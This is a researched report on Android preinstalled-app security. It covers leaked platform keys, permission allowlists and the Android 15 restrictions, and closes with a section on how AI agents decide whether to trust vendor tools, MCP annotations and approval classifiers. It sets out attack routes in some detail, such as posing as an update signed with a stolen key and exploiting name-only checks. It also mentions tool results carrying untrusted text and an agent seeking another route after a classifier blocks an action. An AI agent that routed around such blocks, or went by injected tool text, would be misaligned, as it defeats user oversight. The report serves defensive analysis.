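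Narrower permissions would have reduced the harm an attacker could do through Showcase. Android already had allowlists by then, which require device makers to approve an app's privileged permissions one by one. Limiting permissions would not have helped against Keenadu, which can grant permissions itself.

### Scans, updates and switching apps off

Google's main defence against preinstalled malware is to scan system images before they reach users. Its partners submit new and updated images to its Build Test Suite, which looks for harmful apps and other security problems. In 2018 the suite stopped 242 images that contained harmful apps, 9to5Google reports. Google's Play Protect service also scans the apps on users' devices. Of the Android devices running it in 2018, 0.45% had a harmful app, down from 0.56% the year before.

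These measures had some success against Triada. Google told the affected manufacturers how to remove it, and they sent clean updates to their customers. The Build Test Suite now looks for signs of Triada in every image it scans.

But a scan of this kind works best on malware that Google already knows about. Keenadu was in Alldocube's firmware by August 2023, two and a half years before Kaspersky's report. Google responded that Play Protect automatically protects users from known versions, according to Ground News' *Android Backdoor Pre-Installed On Devices*. Even so, Play Protect can't repair a system file on a partition that Android doesn't let anyone change.

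The scans also miss many of the devices most at risk. Only 22% of the brands in Gamba and colleagues' survey were certified Android partners. Counterfeit phones don't go through Google's checks. The BadBox 2.0 infections that NCSC-FI describes are mainly on cheap devices from little-known manufacturers. The Play Protect figures don't cover devices that lack the service.

Apps such as Showcase and Transsion's sales app are hard to catch for another reason. iVerify points out that most security software can't identify an app like Showcase as malicious because the app isn't malware. To catch one, someone has to ask whether the phone needs the app and whether the app needs its permissions.

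In the Android Open Source Project's *System security best practices*, Google asks device makers to review all code that has sensitive access, including libraries from other companies, and not to preload tools for diagnosing or repairing phones. In practice, device makers have often done otherwise. Gamba and colleagues found 612 preinstalled apps that, judging by their names, were for factory testing or engineering. Some of these could give any other app complete control of the phone.

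Gamba and colleagues proposed that recognised authorities vouch for the certificates used to sign preinstalled apps, or that a public register list the certificates' owners. They also wanted manufacturers to publish a list of the apps on each phone, with each app's purpose and the company responsible for it. Such a list would help users and regulators deal with companies like Adups, but it would do less against malware like Triada, which was hidden in the manufacturer's system code and wouldn't have been listed.

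Users can protect themselves from some preinstalled apps by disabling them. Kaspersky recommends this for system apps infected with Keenadu, if the owner can find a replacement or do without the app. Kaspersky's instructions require typing a command on a connected computer, which many people are unlikely to manage. Keenadu also infected a face recognition service that unlocks the device. Owners can stop using face unlock, but no other app can replace the service.

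The main Keenadu backdoor is in a library that Android needs to start, so no one can switch that library off. Kaspersky advises people to stop using the tablet until clean firmware is available. Alldocube has since produced several new firmware versions, and Kaspersky checked them at the company's request and found no infection.

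## Lists that name each permission for each app, 2017 to 2025

Android 8.0, released in 2017, let device makers choose which privileged permissions each app in the priv-app folder receives. The maker lists each app's permissions in a file called an allowlist.

### How an entry works

An allowlist is a file in the /etc/permissions directory, written in XML, a format that labels data with tags. The maker can use one file or several. The Android Open Source Project recommends one file for the apps in Android's published code and separate files for the apps a maker adds.

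Suppose a maker preinstalls Lantern Store, an invented app store from an outside company. Its entry might look like this:

```xml
<permissions>
  <privapp-permissions package="com.example.lanternstore">
    <permission name="android.permission.INSTALL_PACKAGES"/>
    <deny-permission name="android.permission.INTERACT_ACROSS_USERS"/>
  </privapp-permissions>
</permissions>
```

The second line gives the app's package name, and the next two lines each grant or deny the app one permission. The line that grants a permission allows Lantern Store to install other apps. The line with the deny-permission tag denies it INTERACT_ACROSS_USERS, which would let the store interact with other user accounts on a shared tablet.

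To get INSTALL_PACKAGES, Lantern Store needs the entry, must be in a priv-app folder, and must request the permission in its manifest. If it also requests DELETE_PACKAGES, which the entry doesn't list, Android 8.0 withholds that permission.

A device maker might need to deny a permission explicitly because it can't always change what an outside company's app requests. Android's own apps can be denied permissions too. The Android project's sample list allows the emergency broadcast app to receive those broadcasts but not to interact across users.

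A phone's storage is divided into partitions, which hold different parts of its software. Up to Android 8.1, all privileged apps were on the /system partition. Since Android 9 they can also be on /product and /vendor, and a list can grant or deny permissions only to apps on its own partition. If Lantern Store is on /product, an entry for it in a list on /system has no effect.

The project's documentation gives no reason for this rule. A plausible one is that different companies can supply the partitions and update them separately. The rule prevents a company that supplies only /vendor from using a list there to give more permissions to an app on /system.

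### A missing entry stops the phone from starting

On Android 8.0, a maker that forgot an entry might not notice until some part of the app failed. Since Android 9, the phone doesn't start if a privileged app requests a privileged permission that the list neither grants nor denies.

The deny-permission tag matters most here. Android's code, in a copy that the e Foundation publishes for its own version of the system, treats a missing permission as a violation only if the maker hasn't explicitly denied it, so the maker must either grant or deny each request.

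While developing a phone, the maker can switch Android to a log mode, in which the phone starts normally and records each missing entry. The maker then completes the list and switches to enforcement.

The Android Open Source Project's compatibility rules now require the allowlist as well as the privileged folder. In the edition for Android 17, each privileged permission must be on the allowlist for the app that receives it. Google's published code enforces this by refusing to start the device, though the written requirement doesn't mention that.

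Makers need list entries only for permissions that the core "android" package defines, so they can grant privileged apps custom permissions of their own without listing them. The e Foundation's copy of the code also exempts apps that arrive in an updated APEX file, a package that contains a system module.

### What the list changed and who writes it

The allowlist applies the principle of least privilege, which is to give each program only the access it needs. Under the old rule, Lantern Store's developer in effect chose the store's privileged permissions by writing its manifest. Now the device maker must approve each one. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the store can still install apps, but can't use privileged permissions that the device maker withheld.

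Outsiders can also inspect the list by unpacking the system image. It shows which permissions the maker approved, whereas a manifest shows only what the app requested. Unlike the public list of apps that Gamba and colleagues proposed, the list doesn't explain why an app needs a permission or identify the company responsible.

When the lists are enforced, updates can no longer add privileged permissions unnoticed. Android 4.4 had already stopped an app's own updates from adding them, but a full system update could still include a new version of the app that requested more. With enforcement on, a phone with that version won't work until the maker has added a line to the list for each new permission.

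The maker may not think hard about each permission it adds to the allowlist. The log mode lists every missing permission, and the Android Open Source Project instructs makers to add them to the allowlist. An engineer in a hurry could copy them all, and Android would accept the result. The compatibility requirement limits grants to permissions on the list but does not require the maker to justify them.

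The more basic weakness is that the company whose judgment is in question writes the list. A maker that chose Adups to supply its updater would presumably have approved the permissions an updater needs, and the app could still have sent personal data to advertisers. Android doesn't show the phone's owner the list or ask them to approve it.

### Why a name needs a key

An allowlist entry identifies an app only by its package name. This is safe for privileged apps because the app must also be in the right folder on the right partition. Anyone can name an app com.example.lanternstore, but only the device maker's system images can put it in that folder. Android therefore relies on the folder to establish where the app came from and uses the name only to find its entry.

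The package name of an app that the user installs is no evidence of who made it. For example, the messaging app WeChat has the package name com.tencent.mm. On a phone without WeChat, the user could install an impostor with that name, and any system code that checks the name but not the signing key would treat it as WeChat.

Android's device policy management role is for an app that manages a phone on behalf of an organisation such as an employer. Under the Android Open Source Project's *Android 16 Compatibility Definition* (2025), a phone maker can choose the app for this role by package name, but must also specify the app's signing certificate unless the app is preloaded.

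### Special treatment for popular apps

Device makers compete over how well popular apps run on their phones, and many have built special treatment for those apps into the system. *Born with a Silver Spoon*, a study by Wang, Zhao and colleagues for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, found that the code that provides this treatment almost never checks whether the app is genuine.

They collected 686 system images from 46 makers, covering more than 323 phone models and versions of Android from 4.0 to 14. They also listed 200 popular apps, taking the top 100 from Google Play in the United States and the top 100 from Tencent's app store in China. Their software then searched each image in three steps:

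1. It mapped how the system's code runs and how data moves through it.
2. It looked for places where the code compared an app's package name with another piece of text, or used a fixed name directly. It traced the text back to its source, which could be the code itself or a separate file, and kept the cases that involved one of the 200 apps.
3. It followed the package name in both directions from that point to see whether the code also fetched the app's signing certificate for comparison. If not, it flagged the case as a potential vulnerability.

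The search found 3,085 instances. Only seven had an adequate check of the app's identity, so the other 3,078 were potential vulnerabilities. Images from iQOO, Oppo and Realme averaged over 100 hardcoded names each. Google's devices had none. Some of the code came from suppliers. For example, a MediaTek file on phones from 19 makers adjusted the screen resolution settings for Tencent's video app.

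Wang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on two phones. On the first, the system automatically let certain apps display over other apps, which users normally have to allow in the settings. The researchers made two apps that were identical except for their package names. Only the one named com.tencent.mm got the access when they installed it.

The second phone scanned apps for viruses before installing them, but skipped the scan for apps with one of a few names, including that of an Alipay security app. The researchers tried to install malware under its original name, and the phone scanned it for about five seconds and blocked it. They then gave it the Alipay name, and the phone went straight to the normal installation screen.

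Neither app was in a priv-app folder, so the privileged permission allowlist did not apply to them. On the first phone, a preinstalled security app changed the setting. The security app was a confused deputy, because it had permission to control what other apps may do and used it for any app with the right name. An allowlist could correctly record that permission without showing that an app calling itself WeChat would benefit from it.

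The researchers used a language model to sort the cases by the kind of special treatment:

| Special treatment | Potential cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priority over other apps | 1,622 | Making Tencent's video app the default player |
| Special capabilities | 770 | Copying to the clipboard without the usual notice |
| More precise information | 260 | Frequent location updates when the phone is saving power |
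| Staying active in the background | 127 | Exemption from the system's routine closing of apps |
| System permissions | 77 | Lasting access to certain files without the user's approval |
| Exemption from virus scans | 14 | Leaving an app out of a malware check |
| Unclassified | 208 | |

The model agreed with the researchers on 89 of 100 cases they had classified by hand. They had used the same 100 cases to write its instructions, so it may have been less accurate on the rest. The table is a rough guide to which kinds are common.

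### Confirmed and potential cases

The 3,078 figure counts places where the code uses a popular app's name without checking its key. It doesn't measure how many of these an attacker could exploit, or how many attacks have succeeded.

Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 154 cases by hand and found no errors, but they counted a case as correct if the code used a package name without further verification. The sample therefore shows that the software was good at finding missing checks, but not whether an impostor could gain anything from them.

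The researchers confirmed 22 cases on actual devices and reported them to seven makers. By the time they wrote the paper, three makers were discussing the reports with them, and makers had acknowledged four vulnerabilities and paid rewards. One was listed in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Oppo accepted two of the cases only after the researchers reproduced them on its latest software.

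The researchers chose the 22 from cases they could test on phones they had, and left out the two largest categories, priority and special capabilities, to get quicker responses. Those categories make up 78% of the total, so the confirmed cases provide little evidence about most of the 3,078. Because the sample wasn't random, it also can't be used to estimate how many of the others would work.

Some cases are probably harmless. An impostor that moves its notifications up the list is a nuisance, but one that avoids a virus scan could do serious damage. The unclassified cases included code that checked a list of names but that no working function called.

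An attacker also has to persuade someone to install the impostor on a phone that doesn't have the real app. Such phones are often easy to find. In 3,025 of the cases, at least one of the favoured apps didn't come with the phone. In 2,497, the app was popular in a different region from the one the image was for. For example, the researchers found special treatment for WeChat on phones for the US market, although most of its users are in China. They suggest that makers adapting a system for export remove the irrelevant apps but leave the code that favours them.

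Google's developer registry, introduced after the study, should make the first condition harder to meet on certified phones, because an impostor would normally have to use the slower route for unregistered apps.

The study could also have missed cases, because it covered 200 apps from two countries and couldn't detect lists that phones download after they go on sale. The researchers couldn't reliably estimate how many cases their software missed. In images from four makers, the number of cases tended to rise with newer versions of Android.

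The conference's reviewers wanted more demonstrations of working attacks, and thought the focus on Chinese makers and apps limited how far the findings generalise. Wang and colleagues replied that they had included other makers and found fewer cases among them. Half of their app list came from the United States, and the ten apps with the most cases included WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. The collection of images was still not a representative sample of phones in use, so the totals don't measure the share of Android users who are exposed.

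### Limits on favouring apps

Android's compatibility rules restrict some of the ways a device maker can favour particular apps. A maker must not guarantee standard behaviour only for apps it has selected, and must not restrict an app because it is unpopular. Users must be able to see which apps are exempt from battery-saving measures. The Android 17 rules also forbid makers from using allowlists to bypass the system's limits on app memory.

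It is less clear whether these rules forbid giving a popular app something extra while every other app gets the standard treatment. They also mainly concern fairness between apps, so a maker could follow all four and still identify a favoured app by its name alone.

Wang and colleagues suspect that makers avoid key checks because keeping other companies' certificates up to date is a lot of work. If a developer changed its key and the maker was slow to update the list, the real app might stop working properly. But Android can supply an app's earlier signing certificates along with its current one, and a maker's code could use them to recognise an app whose developer had replaced its key in the approved way.

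## Leaked platform keys and the Android 15 restriction, 2022 to 2024

Before Android 15, an app signed with a device maker's platform key could get almost any permission on that maker's phones, even if the user had downloaded it from a website. This was safe only while the key stayed secret. In November 2022 Google disclosed that someone had signed malware with platform keys, and journalists soon traced some of the keys to Samsung, LG and other companies.

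### The 2022 report

On 11 November 2022, Łukasz Siewierski of Google's Android security team filed the report with the Android Partner Vulnerability Initiative, Google's programme for security problems in device makers' versions of Android. Google made it public on 30 November. According to Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022), the report listed ten platform certificates and the hashes of malware samples with matching signatures.

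Every phone carries a copy of its maker's certificate, so the certificates were never secret. The signed samples were the evidence of a leak, because only someone with the private key, or with access to a machine that could use it, could have signed them.

flyingpenguin's *Android Platform Certificates Compromised* quotes Siewierski's explanation of the danger. Malware with the platform's signature could ask to share the core package's user ID, android.uid.system, and so escape Android's permission checks altogether. The privileged permission allowlist was no obstacle, because Android checks it only for apps that came with the phone, as the e Foundation's copy of the code shows.

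Google's report didn't name the makers or the affected phones, but the samples were on VirusTotal, where a file's record often shows whose key signed it. 9to5Google used those records to identify Samsung, LG, MediaTek, Revoview and Szroco, which makes Walmart's Onn tablets. Some of the certificates remained unidentified.

SC Media's *malware apps signed with android platform certificates* gives the samples' package names, including com.sec.android.musicplayer, which resembles the name of a Samsung app, and com.metasploit.stage, named after Metasploit, a security testing toolkit that attackers also use. The samples included adware, programs that steal information and programs that download other malware.

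### How the keys got out

No public account explains how the keys leaked. Rapid7 first reasoned that a sophisticated attacker must have obtained them, since companies guard such keys closely. But most of the malware was crude, and government hackers would be unlikely to waste a platform key on adware, so Rapid7 thought the keys might have been widely available. If so, more careful attackers could also have had them, and their malware would have been less likely to turn up on VirusTotal.

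Erick Galinkin, an analyst at Rapid7, said in IT Brew's *Danger of leaked platform certificates raises questions about security for Android phones* that there was no way to tell whether these ten certificates were the only ones leaked or "just the tip of the iceberg".

The dates are also uncertain. 9to5Google puts the first report of the problem in May 2022, six months before the public report, but VirusTotal had scanned some of the samples as early as 2016. It is unclear how many phones the malware reached, if any. IT Brew wrote that attackers had used the certificates to install adware on people's phones, while SC Media reported that the samples' role in any malware campaign was uncertain.

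### What Google and Samsung replied

Google said that device makers acted promptly once it told them about the keys. It also said that it had added detection of the malware to the Build Test Suite's scans, that Play Protect could detect the malware, and that it had no indication the malware had ever been on Google Play.

Samsung told XDA Developers, a website about Android, that it had learned of the issue in 2016, had issued security patches since then, and knew of no security incidents. iPhone in Canada's *Samsung’s Android App-Signing Security Key Leaks, Used to Sign Malware Apps* concluded that Samsung had been signing app updates with a leaked key for six years.

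Samsung was still using the key after Google's disclosure. *Leaked Signing Keys Are Being Used to Sign Malware* (Schneier, 2022) quotes a report that Samsung Pay, Samsung Account, the Bixby assistant, the phone app and many others were signed with the key. A search for the key on APKMirror, a site that archives Android apps, returned 101 pages of results, including some updates from the day of the search.

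This is hard to reconcile with the assurance in Siewierski's report that all affected companies had taken measures to limit the effect on users. 9to5Google couldn't tell what those measures were. flyingpenguin complained that phone owners had no way of knowing whether they were affected.

Someone with a stolen platform key still had to get an app onto the phone, which in practice meant persuading the owner to install it from outside Google Play. They also couldn't use the key to sign system updates, as Rapid7 pointed out.

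A thief could also add malware to a copy of Bixby and sign it with Samsung's key, and Android would accept it as an update to the real Bixby. 9to5Google notes that this would work even if the real app had come from an official store. Google advised device makers to sign as few apps as possible with the platform key, which would also leave a thief fewer apps to replace.

### Why a maker can't simply cancel a platform key

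Android has no service for notifying phones that a key has been stolen. Developers create their own certificates, so no certificate authority is responsible for revoking them. The verification steps in the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3* compare keys, hashes and signatures inside the app file, but they don't check whether the key's owner has revoked it.

A phone maker has to send a system update in which the core package is signed with a new key to make a phone reject a stolen platform key. A phone that no longer receives updates will keep accepting the stolen key.

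Windows does have a way to cancel certificates, but it has worked poorly. Certificate authorities check developers' identities before issuing them code-signing certificates, and can revoke the certificates later. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, a February 2026 security conference paper by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, examined over 3.2 million malicious Windows files that carried some kind of signature. Most of the clearly harmful files had signatures that Windows would reject, often copied from other software. But attackers had also signed malware with 11,797 certificates from recognised authorities, which had revoked only 2,072 of them, or 17.56%. Of the 228,206 malware samples signed with these certificates, 91,346 still passed Windows' official signature check, which takes revocation into account.

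The researchers identified 284 certificates with stolen keys. They probably missed others, because they relied largely on the reasons authorities gave for revoking certificates, and most certificates had no such reason. Malware signed with stolen keys was detected on VirusTotal an average of 66 days after signing, compared with 25 days for malware signed with certificates that attackers had obtained by impersonating a real company, and 39 days for certificates in the name of an invented one.

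In 78% of the theft cases, harmless software with the same certificate continued to appear afterwards, much as Samsung's updates did. This makes revocation awkward, since it can also disrupt the owner's genuine programs. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), the industry body that sets rules for certificate authorities, knows of no simple general solution that is fair to the owner and stops abuse quickly.

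Windows partly addresses this problem with timestamps. A trusted service can record when a signature was made, so the certificate authority can revoke a certificate from a particular date and leave software signed earlier valid. Android's verification steps include no such timestamp. Immediately banning a platform key would also block the phone maker's core package, which the phone needs to run.

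In large Windows campaigns, most attackers prefer to set up a shell company and obtain a certificate in its name rather than use a stolen key, according to the CA/Browser Forum. It says stolen certificates tend to be used by better-resourced groups. No authority issues Android platform keys, so a shell company can't get one this way, but it might pass the identity check in Google's new developer registry.

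### Replacing a key

In the report, Siewierski advised the affected companies to replace their platform keys and investigate how they had lost the old ones. Android 9 had introduced key rotation, which lets an app change its key, as part of version 3 of the signature scheme.

When a maker uses its old key, A, to authorise a new key, B, the app file contains the chain of certificates from A to B, which a phone with the old version of the app can follow. If the maker later moves to a third key, it uses B to authorise that one.

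The chain also records what the app will still accept from each old key. Android's code, in a copy published by AICP, an independent version of Android, lists five of these "capabilities":

| Capability | If the app leaves it with the old key |
|---|---|
| Installed data | The app accepts data from an installed version signed with the old key |
| Shared user ID | Apps signed with the old key can share a user ID with the app |
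| Permission | Apps signed with the old key can get signature permissions that the app defines |
| Rollback | A version signed with the old key can replace the app |
| Auth | Authentication access that depends on the old key continues |

The permission capability matters most after a platform key leaks. If the maker signs the core package with a new key, B, but leaves this capability with the leaked key, A, malware signed with A can still get the platform's signature permissions. To prevent this, the maker must first sign its own apps with B, so that they keep their permissions, and then remove the capability from A.

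Groover's *Grant signature permission to requesting app with common signer* shows how Android applies this. The current key of the app that defined the permission always qualifies, but an older key qualifies only if that app has let it keep the permission capability. A thief might use A to authorise a new key, C, and sign malware with C. The malware and the core package would then have A in common, but Android would still refuse the permission because A no longer has the capability.

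The Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.1* warns that giving the old key the rollback capability defeats the purpose of rotation, because someone with that key can sign an update that switches the app back to it. But before Android 12, the system couldn't restore the previous version of an app that had just changed keys unless the old key had this capability.

Rotation had other problems that would have given a maker reason to hesitate:

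- Before Android 12, two apps that had started with the same key and moved to different new ones could no longer share signature permissions.
- Before Android 11, an update to one app in a shared user ID could overwrite the record of old keys for the whole group.
- When a system update changed the signatures of apps with a shared user ID, Android's check did not take rotation into account until the code for Android 13, according to the e Foundation's *Use key rotation aware check when sharedUID signatures change on OTA*.

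Apps that share a user ID also depend on each other's schedules for changing keys. If one app stops accepting the old key for sharing the ID, no newly installed app can join the group until every member has moved to a new key, according to a comment in the Android Open Source Project's code.

Since Android 13, the standard signing tools have by default applied a new key only on phones with Android 13 or later, while older phones continue to use the original key. A maker that wants one app file to work on both older and newer phones has to sign it with both keys. This may partly explain why Samsung's leaked key kept appearing on new updates, though Samsung hasn't said so.

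Android 17 added another use for rotation. The Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.2* lets developers sign an app with two new keys at once, one of them designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Android treats this as a key rotation. The project recommends leaving the rollback capability with the old key at first, in case something goes wrong, and removing it once the new keys have proved reliable. Until then, anyone who has stolen the old key can use it to replace the app.

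### The Android 15 allowlist, test by test

Android 15, released in 2024, limited what a platform key could do for an app that wasn't preinstalled on the phone. Zhang wrote the code for Google in *Add signature permission allowlist*. The documentation describes the change as giving device makers control they had lacked, and doesn't mention the 2022 leak. In June 2024, Freni (2024) was preparing compatibility tests for the restriction in *Add signature permission allowlist to cts shim*.

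When an app requests a signature permission, Android now goes through these tests:

1. **Common signer.** Does the app share a signer with the app that defined the permission, or with the core package? An old key counts only if it still has the permission capability. If there is no match, Android doesn't grant the permission on the basis of the signature.
2. **Platform permission.** Did the core package define the permission? If another app did, the match is enough and Android grants it.
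3. **Preinstalled.** Did the app come with the phone, and is it still the original version? If so, Android grants the permission.
4. **Requested by the factory version.** If the app came with the phone but has since received an update, did the preinstalled version request this permission? If so, Android grants it.
5. **On the list.** In all other cases, does the allowlist name this app and this permission? If so, Android grants it.
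6. **Debuggable build.** If the app has failed the last three tests, Android writes a warning to the log. It still grants the permission on a debuggable build, a version of the system for developers, but refuses it on the version that ordinary buyers get.

An app that lacks a required entry in the signature permission allowlist can still run. Android treats it as though it didn't have the platform's signature, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Signature permission allowlist*. The missing entry doesn't stop the phone from starting, unlike a missing entry in the privileged permission allowlist.

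The second test depends only on who defined the permission, so the list covers both plain signature permissions and those that a privileged app can also get, such as INSTALL_PACKAGES. The device maker writes this list, as it does the privileged list, and the entries in both have nearly the same format. A later change, Zhang's *Allow APEX to customize signature permission allowlist*, lets APEX packages, which contain system modules, include entries too.

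### The list for shared user IDs

A list of permissions would do little to restrict an app running under android.uid.system. Android 15 therefore has a second list, which names the non-preinstalled, platform-signed apps that may join a shared user ID.

Android refuses to install a platform-signed app that asks to join a shared UID if the app isn't on the allowlist, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Platform-signed shared UID allowlist*. The default allowlist file in Buynytskyy's *Allowlist for platform signed package/sharedUid-s* has one entry, for a test app. Debuggable builds are exempt from this restriction too.

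The rule applies only to new installations. In testing, Google's engineers found that a phone would delete apps already installed on it if they broke the new rule. Fan's *prevent previously installed apps from being uninstalled on reboots* let those apps stay. The change protects legitimate software, but it would presumably also let malware that had joined the system's user ID under Android 14 survive the upgrade.

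Google also wrote a broader check that could reject any platform-signed app that hadn't come with the phone, whatever permissions it requested. The e Foundation's copy of the code contains this check, but Google left it switched off. The check would have blocked malware, but also software that phone makers sign for other companies.

### A stolen key on Android 14 and Android 15

Suppose a thief signs Pocket Torch, an invented flashlight app, with a device maker's platform key. The app's manifest requests INSTALL_PACKAGES. The thief puts the app on a website, and someone with one of the maker's phones installs it.

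On Android 14, the phone compares Pocket Torch's signer with the core package's. They match, so Pocket Torch gets INSTALL_PACKAGES and can install other malware without the user's approval. The thief could go further by requesting android.uid.system in the manifest, which would make Pocket Torch run as part of the system.

On Android 15, Pocket Torch's signer still matches that of the core package, which defines INSTALL_PACKAGES. But the app didn't come with the phone and isn't on the allowlist, so it doesn't get the permission. The flashlight still works, and the app can ask the user for ordinary permissions such as location. If its manifest asks for android.uid.system, the phone won't install it.

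The table compares other approaches the thief might then try on phones sold to the public. The results for the last three are inferences from the code, except for the refusal in the bottom row, which Google's documentation confirms.

| What the thief's app does | Android 14 | Android 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests INSTALL_PACKAGES as a new app | Granted | Refused |
| Asks to join android.uid.system as a new app | Installed, runs as the system | Installation fails |
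| Uses the name of a listed app that the phone doesn't have | Gets the platform's signature permissions it requests | Gets the permissions on that app's entry |
| Poses as an update to a preinstalled platform-signed app and requests the same signature permissions | Granted | Granted |
| Poses as such an update and requests additional signature permissions | Granted | Refused unless listed |

The most serious gap is probably that a fake app can pose as an update to a preinstalled one. The code checks whether the preinstalled version requested a permission, but not whether the maker wrote the update. A fake version signed with the stolen key would therefore keep every signature permission that the real app had. The Android Open Source Project confirms that permissions an update adds need an entry on the list, while those the original app requested are unaffected.

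How much the thief gains from this depends on the app. A fake update to a preinstalled music player might give the thief little, but one to a settings app could give a great deal. If the real app runs under the system's user ID, a fake update might keep that ID, because the rule on shared user IDs applies to apps that didn't come with the phone. Following Google's advice to sign fewer apps with the platform key would help here.

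The thief would still have to persuade the owner to install the fake update from outside the official stores, and Play Protect might detect it as malware. Google's developer registry may be less useful against this attack, because the update would have the right package name and certificate.

The fake listed app exploits a different weakness, which is that list entries identify an app by package name alone. Android also requires the platform signature, which would normally exclude an impostor, but someone with the stolen key can produce it. The attack works only on a phone without the real app, and the fake gets only the permissions in that app's list entry.

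The Android 15 restriction also leaves out custom permissions. Groover's code lets a platform-signed app get signature permissions that other apps define, and the Android 15 list covers only permissions from the core package. Pocket Torch could therefore probably still get signature permissions that the maker's own apps define. Gamba and colleagues found that preinstalled software defines thousands of custom permissions, though not all are at the signature level.

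The new rules make a stolen platform key much less useful for signing a new app, but the thief can still impersonate software the maker has already approved. To stop that, the maker has to replace the key. The rules also don't protect phones that never receive Android 15, and those phones often never get a new platform key either.

### What the restriction cost other companies

Some outside companies had depended on the old rule. 42Gears sells software that businesses use to manage their phones, tablets and handheld scanners. It includes helper apps called EnterpriseAgent and EASystemPlugin, which device makers sign with their platform keys so that the helpers can change settings ordinary apps can't.

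The signature on these helpers shows that the maker approved them, although another company wrote them. From Android 15, the maker also has to add the helpers to the lists in its firmware. 42Gears warned customers that features could fail or behave unpredictably if the maker didn't do this. It named 38 features that might be affected, including unlocking a device remotely, blocking mobile data and disabling the hardware keys on a device meant for a single task.

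The effect depended on the brand, because some makers offer their own management tools, which 42Gears could use instead. It listed a substitute for 36 of the 38 features on Zebra's devices but for only ten on Datalogic's. Customers would notice little difference if their devices were in Android's fully managed mode, which gives an employer's management app wide control without a platform signature.

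42Gears said it was asking device makers to list its helpers, and strongly recommended postponing the upgrade to Android 15 until they had. A business that follows this advice keeps its features, but its devices stay on a version of Android where anyone with the maker's platform key can create an app with the same powers as the helper. Once a maker lists a helper, it regains only the permissions listed for it. If the maker's key leaks, a thief could give another app the helper's name and get those permissions on any device where the helper isn't already installed.

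## Whether an AI agent should trust tools from its own vendor, 2025 and 2026

Android grants some permissions according to who made an app, and companies that build AI agents now face a similar choice. In an AI agent, a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching files or sending email. The agent's vendor supplies some of the tools for those actions, and other companies supply the rest. The vendor could let its own tools run without asking the user for permission, since the user has already chosen to trust its agent.

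Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all give some weight to where a tool comes from, but by default none of them lets a tool do everything unchecked just because the company made it.

### How an agent uses a tool

A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that reads a calendar or deletes a file. A first-party tool comes from the same company as the agent or operating system that uses it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools from any company. The agent's software connects to a program called an MCP server, which offers the tools. In July 2026 the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

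A call to an MCP tool goes through these steps:

1. The agent's software asks the server for a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description and the inputs the tool needs.
2. The software gives the list to the model along with the user's request.
3. The model picks a tool and writes the inputs, for example a date for the calendar reader.
4. The software runs the call, asks the user about it or refuses it.
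5. The server carries out the call and returns a result, which the model reads before deciding what to do next.

A vendor that trusts its own tools can skip the question at step 4. But the result at step 5 may contain text that neither the vendor nor the user wrote.

### When to believe a tool's description of itself

An MCP tool can carry labels, called annotations, that describe its behaviour. The agent's software can use them to decide whether to ask the user. Four of them concern risk:

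| Label | What it describes | Assumption if the label is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves everything unchanged | It makes changes |
| destructiveHint | Whether its changes can destroy things instead of only adding to them | They can |
| idempotentHint | Whether it is safe to repeat a call with the same inputs | It isn't |
| openWorldHint | Whether the tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | It does |

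The developer of a Model Context Protocol server writes the annotations that describe its tools, and a dishonest developer could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The protocol's specification therefore requires the agent's software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

The final rule was a compromise under which every label is a hint, and each agent's developer decides how much weight to give it. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how software could use a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, wanted software to ignore labels from untrusted servers.

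The developer also decides which servers to trust. A company might trust the servers it runs itself and distrust one from the internet, but the blog post says most agent software treats every installed server as trusted. That is a weaker test than Android's signature check. An MCP server's self-reported name can't establish trust either. The specification warns that two servers can have the same name, much as two Android apps can have the same package name.

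An AI agent's software uses provenance more narrowly than Android does for signature permissions. Provenance gives the software a reason to believe that a tool only reads files, but the software still has to decide whether reading those files needs the user's approval.

The Model Context Protocol's general principles describe tools as arbitrary code execution and call for explicit user consent before any tool runs, with no exception for the vendor's own tools. But the protocol can't enforce these principles, and current agents make many tool calls without asking the user.

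### Signed servers on Windows

Microsoft has made provenance a condition for MCP servers that want a place in Windows' own list. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025), published that May, set out five planned requirements for the list, which it calls a registry:

- The developer must sign the server's code, so that Windows can establish where it came from and Microsoft can revoke it.
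- The server can't change the definitions of its tools while it is running.
- The server's interfaces must undergo security testing.
- The server must have a package identity, which Windows uses to recognise an installed app.
- The server must declare the privileges it needs.

Microsoft described the list as subject to change. In November 2025, it announced a public preview of MCP support on Windows (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's registration guide for the preview keeps the identity requirement. Agents can't access a server through the registry if it was installed directly without a package identity, unless the user turns on a setting that reduces protections. The guide doesn't mention signing.

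Only the first and fourth requirements concern who made the server. The others limit what it can do or test how well it works. By default, servers in the registry also run in a separate Windows session under a separate account, without direct access to the user's files, settings or passwords. Microsoft applies this limit to its own software too, and its preview documentation says the containment covers every server that comes with Windows.

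The containment has a gap that resembles Android's shared user IDs. When a server needs the user's files, Windows asks the user for permission but grants it to the program that hosts the agent, so every other MCP server that program uses also gets access. A user who agrees because the request came from one of Windows' own servers may also be giving the files to an outside company's server, which can reach the internet even when contained.

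### Default approval rules in two coding agents

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and run software. Both have built-in tools and can connect to outside ones through MCP.

Claude Code has several permission modes. In Manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews such actions instead. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is now the usual starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It handles each action in this order:

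1. If the user has written a rule that allows, forbids or requires a question about the action, the rule normally applies.
2. Claude Code approves read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, apart from certain protected files.
3. The classifier reviews everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

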